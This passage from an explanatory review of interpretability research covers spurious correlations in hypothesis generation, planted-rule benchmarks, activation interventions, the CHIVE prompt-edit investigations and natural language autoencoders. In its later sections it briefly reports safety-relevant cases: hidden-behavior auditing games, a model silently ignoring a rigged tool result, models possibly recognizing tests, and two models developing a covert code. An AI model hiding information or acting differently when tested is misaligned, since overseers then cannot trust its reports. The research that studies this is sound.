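A hypothesis can predict well on held-out texts and still name the wrong property, because the held-out texts contain the same coincidences as the rest. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from speeches in the US Congress. HypotheSAEs had picked out the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as one of the best predictors that a speaker was Republican (p < 0.001). But the phrase comes mainly from the majority party, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase predicted Democrats.

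Sengupta and colleagues found this with their system, ExperiGen. One language model proposes a hypothesis, and another chooses and runs a statistical test. The first can then revise the hypothesis or ask for another test. When ExperiGen controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted the party, and ExperiGen rejected the hypothesis. In a manual review, data scientists rejected fewer than 5 percent of the hypotheses ExperiGen had accepted, compared with 20 to 25 percent for earlier methods.

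Prediction accuracy didn't reveal the problem. On the congressional speeches, GPT-4o identified the party 73.9 percent of the time with hypotheses from HypotheSAEs and 73.7 percent of the time when it reasoned step by step without any hypotheses. A language model that has already learned how politicians talk can predict well whatever hypothesis it is given, so this accuracy partly reflects that earlier learning.

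*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) builds the control into HypotheSAEs. It cites a finding that mentioning national parks predicts a politician's party only because some states have much more public land than others. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | Republicans who mention parks | Democrats who mention parks | Validity |
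|---|---|---|---|
| States with much public land | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| Other states | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0 |
| All states | 41 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.27 |

The researcher names the variable to control for, here the type of state. The method then subtracts each group's average from the feature activations and the outcomes, leaving only differences within groups. It also gives small groups extra weight. Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that they knew the true differences. When the relevant topics were rarest, the method had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for ordinary lasso.

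Averaging over groups fails when a difference changes direction between them, as it did with "I ask unanimous consent". For such cases, Xu and colleagues add a separate term for each combination of feature and group. Of the methods they tested, only this one recovered reversed differences, but it adds many more terms, many of them estimated from very few texts.

All these controls require that someone, or some model, think of the right variable, and that the variable vary in the data. If every session in the data had a Republican majority, no regression could separate the majority party from the Republican Party. Likewise, in the refusal example, the prompts that request a dose are exactly the ones that mention milligrams.

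Random assignment removes this limit. Sengupta and colleagues worked with a large consumer brand to test the hypothesis that visitors are more likely to fill in web forms that are horizontally centered and have a soft shadow. A random half of the visitors saw the new design, which brought in 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one. The design clearly caused the increase. But because the test combined both changes, it can't show whether centering alone was responsible, which would make "centered with a soft shadow" too narrow.

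### Correcting for many hypotheses

The more hypotheses a system tests, the more will pass by luck. If 10,000 features have no connection with an outcome, about 500 of them will have p-values below 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a feature must have a p-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery under 5 percent, but it discards many real differences.

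Zhong and colleagues used a more lenient rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted hypotheses to q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times q/m, and accepts everything up to that point. They tested 21 hypotheses with q = 0.10 and accepted 13, about one of which may be false. The 21 were hand-picked from the 3,296 the system had produced, partly because they looked likely to pass. The 13 are credible because people judged them on fresh texts, but we can infer little about the other 3,275 from the pass rate.

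A correction for multiple testing can easily count too few tests. ExperiGen applies a Bonferroni correction across the successive revisions of one hypothesis, but starts a new correction for each new hypothesis. In 40 such rounds with no real effects to find, a 5 percent risk of a false discovery in each round would still produce about two on average. Sengupta and colleagues partly address this by testing the final hypotheses again on held-out data.

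Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, treats all of an SAE's roughly 10,000 features as hypotheses from the start and tests them together, even when there are only a few hundred texts. The researcher chooses a number k, and the procedure limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. Tolerating a few errors makes it easier to detect real effects. A language model describes features only after they pass, so nobody can adjust the wording to improve a result. The model writes new descriptions from the texts under study because the labels that come with an SAE are often poor on new kinds of data. Carlson then scores each description separately on held-out texts, because a real effect can still get a bad label.

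Correcting for multiple tests reduces chance findings, but it doesn't filter out hypotheses at the wrong level of abstraction. In the refusal example, "asks about medicine" and "asks for a child's dose" are both at the wrong level, but each does separate refused prompts from answered ones. Their p-values are far below 0.000005, so both would pass a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests.

### Recovering a rule that someone planted

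Nobody knows the right answer in real data, so several research teams have planted a rule in artificial data and checked whether a method finds it. Zhong and colleagues built 300 pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. In one example, collection A was all in English and mostly about sports, and collection B was all in French and mostly about art. If the goal was to compare topics, the right answer was "is sports-related". Language separated the two collections at least as well as topic did, so the system needed the goal to determine which difference to report. With GPT-4 proposing hypotheses, the full system gave the right answer 27 percent of the time. This fell to 15 percent without the goal, 8 percent without the step that scores hypotheses on the data, and 5 percent without either.

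Zhou and colleagues gave HypoGeniC an easier test. In an artificial shoe shop, customers always bought shoes that matched their shirts, and descriptions of the customers also gave their age, height, hat and bag. All three language models they tried found the rule.

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made such tests harder in controlled steps. It has 194 data sets, most of them artificial. One group concerns college admissions, with planted rules such as "students with an A in math and at least one publication are admitted". Liu and colleagues can vary the number of relevant and irrelevant properties, the number of conditions combined in a rule, and the share of outcomes flipped at random. In other data sets, they hide the relevant properties in ordinary-sounding posts instead of listing them.

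The score, called the hypothesis discovery rate, is the share of relevant properties that the hypotheses mention, multiplied by a rating of how accurately the hypotheses describe the effect of those properties. GPT-4o assigns this rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the rates for HypoGeniC with two language models.

| Setting | DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
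| One relevant property, no complications | 94% | 75% |
| Some outcomes flipped at random | 40% | 36% |
| Irrelevant properties added | 38% | 42% |

Rules that combine two conditions caused little difficulty, and two other models did better on them than on rules with one condition. With deeper combinations, the best rate fell to 39 percent.

The models' expectations also affected their results. Liu and colleagues reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in math got in. Three of the four models still found the simplest reversed rules, but the average success rate on complex ones fell below 15 percent. An explainer may have the same difficulty with a network that has learned something odd, which is when an auditor particularly needs a correct description.

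### Were the wrong answers too broad or too narrow?

*HypoBench* doesn't sort errors by direction, but its scores give some clues. Averaged over all the artificial data sets, HypoGeniC's hypotheses mentioned 93 to 98 percent of the relevant properties, but their accuracy about the effects was only 0.43 to 0.48. The models usually identified the relevant properties but did not explain how they fit together. OpenAI's o3, which saw all the training data at once and wrote 20 hypotheses, showed the same pattern on the admissions rules.

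| Depth of the planted rule | Relevant properties mentioned | Accuracy about their effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.25 |

Under the scoring instructions, "students with an A in math are admitted" gets half credit when the true rule also requires publications. By the same logic, a hypothesis with only one of four required conditions would get 0.25, which is what o3 scored at depth 4. Leaving out a required condition makes a hypothesis too broad, so these scores are consistent with a tendency toward broad errors, but they don't prove it. A hypothesis also loses points if it gets the direction of an effect wrong, and some planted rules have several routes to admission, where leaving one out makes the hypothesis too narrow.

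The scoring can also reward hypotheses that are too narrow, because GPT-4o is instructed to ignore irrelevant additions as long as the main relationship is right. For example, "Students with an A in math who play the violin are admitted" could get full marks even if the violin has nothing to do with admission. There is also no penalty for mentioning many properties, and with 20 hypotheses, o3 had room to cover almost all of them. A benchmark for the level of abstraction would need to apply each hypothesis to new cases and count both the cases it wrongly includes and those it wrongly leaves out, as precision and recall do.

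An older benchmark, FIND (2023), gives more direct evidence. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues wrote functions with known structure, including numerical formulas, operations on words and imitations of neurons. A language model agent chose inputs, saw the outputs and then described the function. Although the agent could test any input, its descriptions tended to be too broad, capturing a function's overall behavior but missing local details, such as a range of inputs where a different rule applied.

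The models in these tests are old. FIND dates from the time of GPT-4, and the newest model in the February 2026 version of *HypoBench* is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. o3 averaged 0.52 on the 11 data sets it attempted. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the recovery rates are better evidence about which kinds of rule are difficult than about how often a current model would fail.

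Planted rules are also simpler than real ones in ways that a stronger model would not change. *HypoBench* expresses each rule in English, so a correct English description always exists, which is not true of every unit in a network. In the artificial election posts, Liu and colleagues combined every political phrase with every other, so no irrelevant phrase always accompanied a relevant one. A method could therefore get a perfect score on those posts and still accept "I ask unanimous consent" as a sign that a speaker is Republican.

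## Changing the prompt or the network to test for a cause

The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed characteristic of Republicans until someone compared congressional sessions in which different parties held the majority. Researchers studying a language model can create such a comparison even if their data don't contain one, by changing part of the prompt or an activation inside the network and running the model again. These interventions can separate properties that always occur together in recorded text.

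### Swapping one activation for another

Huang and colleagues first audited which texts activate GPT-2's neurons, then tested whether the model uses those neurons as their descriptions suggest. Suppose a neuron's description is "years", and the model reliably completes the prompt "The year after Y is".

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
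3. Look at the answer. If the neuron tells the rest of the network which year it is, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap has the predicted result. In principle, swaps can also test how general a description should be. An activation recorded on "The year after 1987 is" should change the answer to 1988 if the neuron represents all years, but not if it represents only the years from 2000 to 2003.

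Huang and colleagues tested descriptions more coarsely. They sorted about 80,000 of them into four groups (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), so "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" counted as "numbers". The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked neurons by their descriptions' scores and swapped the top-ranked ones at the same time.

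On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as the same number of randomly chosen ones. Neurons described as "numbers" had more effect than random ones. But neurons chosen for being active on the relevant words, without using descriptions, had far more effect on every task. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons chosen this way, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

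A failed swap is weak evidence against a description of what activates a neuron. If hundreds of neurons represent the year, the others still represent 2023 after one changes. The neuron may also matter for another task. But anyone who wants to change how the model handles years can't rely on the label "years" to find the right neuron.

### Describing a unit by its effect

Some descriptions name a unit's effect on the output, as with the feature that produces words related to reputation. Paulo and colleagues grade such descriptions with an intervention score. They let the model continue a prompt normally, then have it continue the same prompt while they amplify the feature. A scorer reads both continuations and estimates how probable the description d is given each one. The score is the average of

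log p(d | text with the feature amplified) − log p(d | normal text).

The second term penalizes generic descriptions. Suppose amplifying a feature raises the probability of the description "words about reputation" from 0.001 to 0.02, and the probability of "nouns" from 0.02 to 0.03. "Words about reputation" scores log 20, or about 3.0, and "nouns" scores log 1.5, or about 0.4, although "nouns" is the more probable description of the amplified text.

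A strong enough intervention on a feature can make a model produce the same word every time. That effect is easy to describe but is weak evidence of what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-word probabilities. In this comparison, SAE features scored higher than random ones. Many features that did poorly on tests of their inputs had effects that a language model could describe. The "reputation" feature, for example, had a detection score of only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

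*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) uses two methods to describe features by their effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into words, which gives the words that the feature most promotes or suppresses. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which words' scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns either list of words into a description.

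Two tests check whether a description fits a feature. In the input test, a description passes if five sentences written to fit it activate the feature more strongly, on average, than five neutral sentences. In the output test, a judge reads three sets of text, one written with the feature amplified and the other two each written with a different random feature amplified, and has to pick the set that matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives one example of each test.

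| Basis of the description | Input test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | Output test, Gemma 2 2B SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the strongest activations | 86% | 49% |
| Words the feature's direction promotes | 71% | 57% |
| Words that change when the feature is amplified | 74% | 55% |

Each kind of description did better on its own kind of test, and descriptions that drew on both usually did best. For example, one feature was active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it produced words about war. Together, these suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description that mentioned only business competition would miss this effect, and one that mentioned only war would be a poor way to predict when the feature is active.

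Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output-based descriptions were often more abstract than input-based ones, but their tests can't show which level was right. The description "the word *stop*" is too broad for the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but it passes the input test if at least one of five new sentences containing "stop" activates the feature and the neutral sentences don't. If a fifth of such sentences activate the feature, this happens about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). In the output test, "conflict" might do as well as "war", because texts from two random features are unlikely to be about either.

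### Strong correlations with weak effects

Researchers often choose features for an intervention by how closely their activations track a behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this can select the wrong features. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A standard method ranked 39 features by relevance to the task. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. Guo, Li and Chen selected this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

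They also prove that more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Recorded prompts only show how the output varies across activations that occur naturally. An intervention can push the activations in a direction they never varied in on those prompts, and two networks with identical outputs on every recorded prompt could respond to that push in opposite ways.

Researchers with access to the network can calculate the missing information. For a small intervention, the expected change in the output is the average of Δ · ∇F, where Δ is the change made to the activations and ∇F is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. When Guo and colleagues set single features to zero on four models, this calculation got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from linear classifiers fitted to recorded activations were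 right in only 17 to 35 percent. They can do worse than a coin flip partly because a classifier that uses only the last word's activations predicts no change when a feature is active only on earlier words.

A smaller experiment suggests that highly selective features may have little effect because other parts of the network perform the same function. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Munigety found features that were much more active for one name than for others, but setting fifteen of them to zero at once left the model correct on 98 percent of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56). A label such as "the name Mary" could therefore describe a feature's inputs accurately but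 do little to help an auditor understand how the model chooses its answer.

### Reasoning, or words that accompany it

Several teams have looked for "reasoning" features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many phrases such as "let's break down" and "wait". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features track reasoning or these phrases.

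They selected the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. In one version, they added three such words to a 64-token extract. If a feature tracks reasoning, this should barely change its activation, because the extract still contains no reasoning. Yet across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active.

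That range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues inserted the words in several ways and counted the strongest effect. Across the 14 combinations they report in most detail, the share of features with a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) ranged from 23 to 66 percent.

For 248 of the features that had not responded, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: ordinary text that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of worked solutions that should not. Ordinary text counted if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original solutions, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "I need to figure out" or on formal phrases such as "we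 are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why this might happen, based on the penalty on large activations in SAE training. Suppose a cue word always shifts the model's activations by 1 in the same direction. The reasoning also shifts them by 1 in total, but the shift is spread over 100 directions that vary from one problem to the next, averaging about 0.1 in each. In an idealized SAE with one feature per direction and λ = 0.4, the penalty lowers every feature's activation by 0.2, or to zero if it was below 0.2. The cue word's feature keeps an activation of 0.8, while about 95 of the 100 reasoning features drop to zero.

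These results show that "reasoning" is a poor label for these features. It covers solutions that don't activate them and leaves out ordinary text that does. Narrowing the label to "mathematical reasoning" would not help, because the label is spurious. The results don't rule out an internal representation of reasoning, which could be spread across many features, as the calculation suggests. The definition is also strict, since a feature that tracks both reasoning and its usual wording would not meet it.

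### Predicting answers to edited questions

Changing the prompt can test explanations of a whole behavior, including a model's explanations of its own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) judge an explanation by how well it lets people predict the model's answers to related questions. They call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, the explanation was too broad.

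GPT-4 once said it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation sounded reasonable but misrepresented how GPT-4 answers such questions.

Chen and colleagues had language models write roughly ten related questions for each explanation. People then worked out which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Simulation precision is the share of these implied answers that the model being explained gave. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation covers, so an explanation that applies to more varied questions scores higher.

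On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise, so training a model to give explanations people like may not make its explanations more accurate.

Precision and generality were also unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. If overly broad explanations were the main problem, more general explanations should have been less precise. But the similarity measures were crude, and some just counted shared words, so they may not have measured how broad an explanation was.

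The test detects overly broad explanations better than overly narrow ones. "Eagles can fly" makes no prediction about penguins, so it can't be wrong about them. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds this comparison by having users predict the answers before and after reading the explanation.

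### Finding and explaining unexpected behavior

Most later tests of this kind planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a four-step system for finding and investigating behaviors whose causes nobody had planted.

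1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30 percent of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing it. The question stays the same from then on, so that all later measurements are comparable.
3. Investigate. Opus proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate language model counts how often the behavior occurs.
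4. Verify. A language model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. CHIVE discards investigations with low scores.

A full investigation costs about $2. In one, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and changing it to "I love being accepted" kept the story a comedy. In another, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* 30 times out of 30. The model mentioned the show's popularity in its written reasoning, but it picked the show only 4 times out of 30 when the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom.

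### Three levels for one mistake

CHIVE's main example shows how a series of edits can find the right level of abstraction. A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min`

Since `random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through the arithmetic correctly and then gave the wrong range, 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the two parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

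This edit shows that the names matter, but not why. The cause could be the particular words "max" and "min", any meaningful names, or names that suggest a range. Opus tried other names to find out which.

| Parameter names | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
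| `a`, `b` | 3% |

The explanation "names that suggest a range" fits better than "the names `max` and `min`", which is too narrow because `upper` and `lower` also cause the mistake more than half the time. It also fits better than "meaningful parameter names", which is too broad because `multiplier` and `offset` are meaningful but rarely cause it. Similarly, "red" explains the pigeon's pecking better than "scarlet" or "colored".

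The table supports a slightly more specific description. The word `range` has little effect when paired with `offset`, and neither `max` nor `min` has much effect alone. The effect seems to depend on a pair of names that suggest an upper and a lower limit. Only two such pairs appear in the table, so it would be useful to test others, like `ceiling` and `floor`. The percentages are approximate because each is based on 30 answers, so the difference between 20 and 10 percent is only three answers.

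Other edits ruled out explanations that had nothing to do with names. Removing the surrounding code left the error rate at 93 percent, and a comment explaining what each parameter did lowered it only to 73 percent. But every test used the same function, so we don't know whether similar names cause Gemma to make errors with other functions.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to test whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its behavior. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A second language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult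 one of three tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural language autoencoder, which writes a free-text description of an activation;
- an SAE, which lists the most active features and their labels.

The next table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

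| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two noticeably lowered Gemini's. The tools also did not help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B or when the predictor could make more calls.

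The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and an auditor tries to discover it. If the model is trained to keep a word secret, for example, the auditor can look for a concept that is active just before the model replies but appears nowhere in the prompt. This concept is often the secret word. That strategy doesn't work on CHIVE's behaviors, because their causes are already in the prompt. The auditor can see the names `max` and `min` there, but needs to know whether they caused the mistake.

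The tools seldom supplied that information. Among 479 claims whose edit did change the behavior, the causal link appeared explicitly in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 3 (0.6 percent). Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

Some hints were misleading. Gemma was asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, but wasn't told which channel to look up. It chose "xqc", a name it had copied from another tool's default setting, and changing that default made the behavior disappear. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. The idea that Gemma picks a famous streamer was a spurious explanation, though it fit everything in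 the original conversation.

This evaluation provides little evidence about whether the tools can help choose between neighboring levels of abstraction. Renaming `max` and `min` to `upper` and `lower` showed that the narrow explanation was wrong, but it lowered the error rate by 30 points, which falls between the cutoffs for counting an effect as true or false. The evaluation left out edits like this, so the predictors saw mainly edits with large effects or almost none.

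### Proposing causes is easier than testing them

Defenders of these tools often argue that their main use is to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of an odd behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The team described each behavior, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked them to guess five possible causes. Both models were trained before the cases were published.

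For every combination of model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and for most combinations it was in all 10. There were only four cases, and a judge might accept a guess that is roughly right but too broad. Still, the result suggests that a strong language model can often think of roughly the right cause, and that the harder job is deciding which version of it is correct.

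Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reach a similar conclusion about components inside a network. They used 84 small networks built to run known programs, so they had the correct explanation of each component. A language model agent observed a component, proposed what it did, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the component's activations. If the test failed, the agent tried another hypothesis.

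The agents did better at the general level than the specific one. When sorting components into five broad roles, such as "aggregator", the best agent got 79 percent right. Always guessing the most common role would have scored 44 percent. But no agent's detailed descriptions averaged more than 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partly correct. The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses. Most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run, or tests that never settled the hypotheses.

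### Training a model to predict its own behavior

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about their own past answers, which they were shown. One such question was whether renaming `max` and `min` would have changed the answer. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models improved on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. They predicted their own behavior about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user asked who was at fault in a dispute and gave an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82 percent of the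 cases where the verdict did change and 9 percent of the cases where it did not.

When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Both models may have learned only which kinds of edit usually matter, so accurate predictions don't show that a model has learned to observe its own workings.

Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Vaguer explanations might have done less harm, since the strong predictors could already work out a lot from the conversation.

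### What an edit can miss

An edit often changes more than its author intends. One user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model portrayed Wilson as peace-seeking in 29 of 30 answers. Replacing Wilson with a fictional name reduced this to 3 of 30. Knowledge of the real Wilson is a plausible cause, but the edit also removed a real person from the story, and the model might avoid portraying any real politician as a dictator. Using the name of a real leader known for starting wars would help separate these explanations. CHIVE uses a language model to flag edits that change several things, and this removed about 10 percent of the claims, but that model may miss some changes.

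The investigator also decides which edits to try. If Opus had stopped after trying `a` and `b`, the explanation "the names `max` and `min`" would have fit all its evidence about names. The judge in the final step can check whether the experiments isolate the proposed cause, but it doesn't have the results of edits that nobody tried.

The published results cover the behaviors that are easiest to explain. Some behaviors, such as naming a story's main character Anna instead of Sarah, change with almost any rewording of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out claims about these behaviors and about others that had only a vague cause. This step alone removed between a third and two-thirds of the claims. The tools gave no benefit with or without the filter, so filtering doesn't explain that result. However, because of the filter, the clear causes in CHIVE's examples are not typical of model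 behavior in general.

Some possible causes can't be isolated by editing the prompt. For example, an auditor may suspect that a model behaved well because it recognized a test. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt could also change the task, and the model's answer may never mention the test. In these cases, auditors most want a tool that can read activations but are least able to check its output.

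## Free-text descriptions trained to reconstruct an activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), one of the tools that gave no benefit in the CHIVE experiments, generates several sentences describing a single activation. Unlike an SAE, which is limited to a fixed set of features, an NLA can use any words, so it can describe the activation at any level of abstraction, from "historical writing" to the name of a particular king. It is trained on how well a second model can reconstruct the activation from the description alone.

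### From an activation to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method and applied it to three Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from one layer at one token and writes a description d. The second, the reconstructor, reads d and outputs R(d), a list of numbers as long as h. Training tries to minimize the average squared error,

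L = E‖h − R(d)‖²,

over activations recorded on a large collection of text, with each activation scaled to length 1.

The verbalizer receives h at a point in its prompt where it would normally receive a word. An unmodified copy of the model wasn't trained on activations there and writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and summarizes what a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at each text's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned during the warm start.

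The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained,

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the ones that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In principle, the two models could develop a private code that looks like English. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

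### Right theme, wrong details

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, gives an example of an error. The model was writing a couplet about a hungry man and a carrot, and an NLA description falsely quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such confabulations by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each claim with the text. About 64 percent of the claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of those naming a person, source or other entity and 24 percent of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but wrongly described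 the text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals.

Part of this difference between themes and details would appear even if the NLA were guessing. "Korean history" is true of far more texts than "King Jungjong", so a random guess at the theme is more likely to be right. A theme is informative only if it also distinguishes the text from others, and there is good evidence that NLA descriptions do this. A language model given only a description can usually pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

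Repetition is another sign that a claim is reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. This repetition is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent descriptions would be, because neighboring activations come from nearly the same text and can lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

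The team used repetition to interpret a case in which Opus 4.6 seemed to hide something. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

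### A hypothesis about the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch.

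Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model began its reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to represent the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

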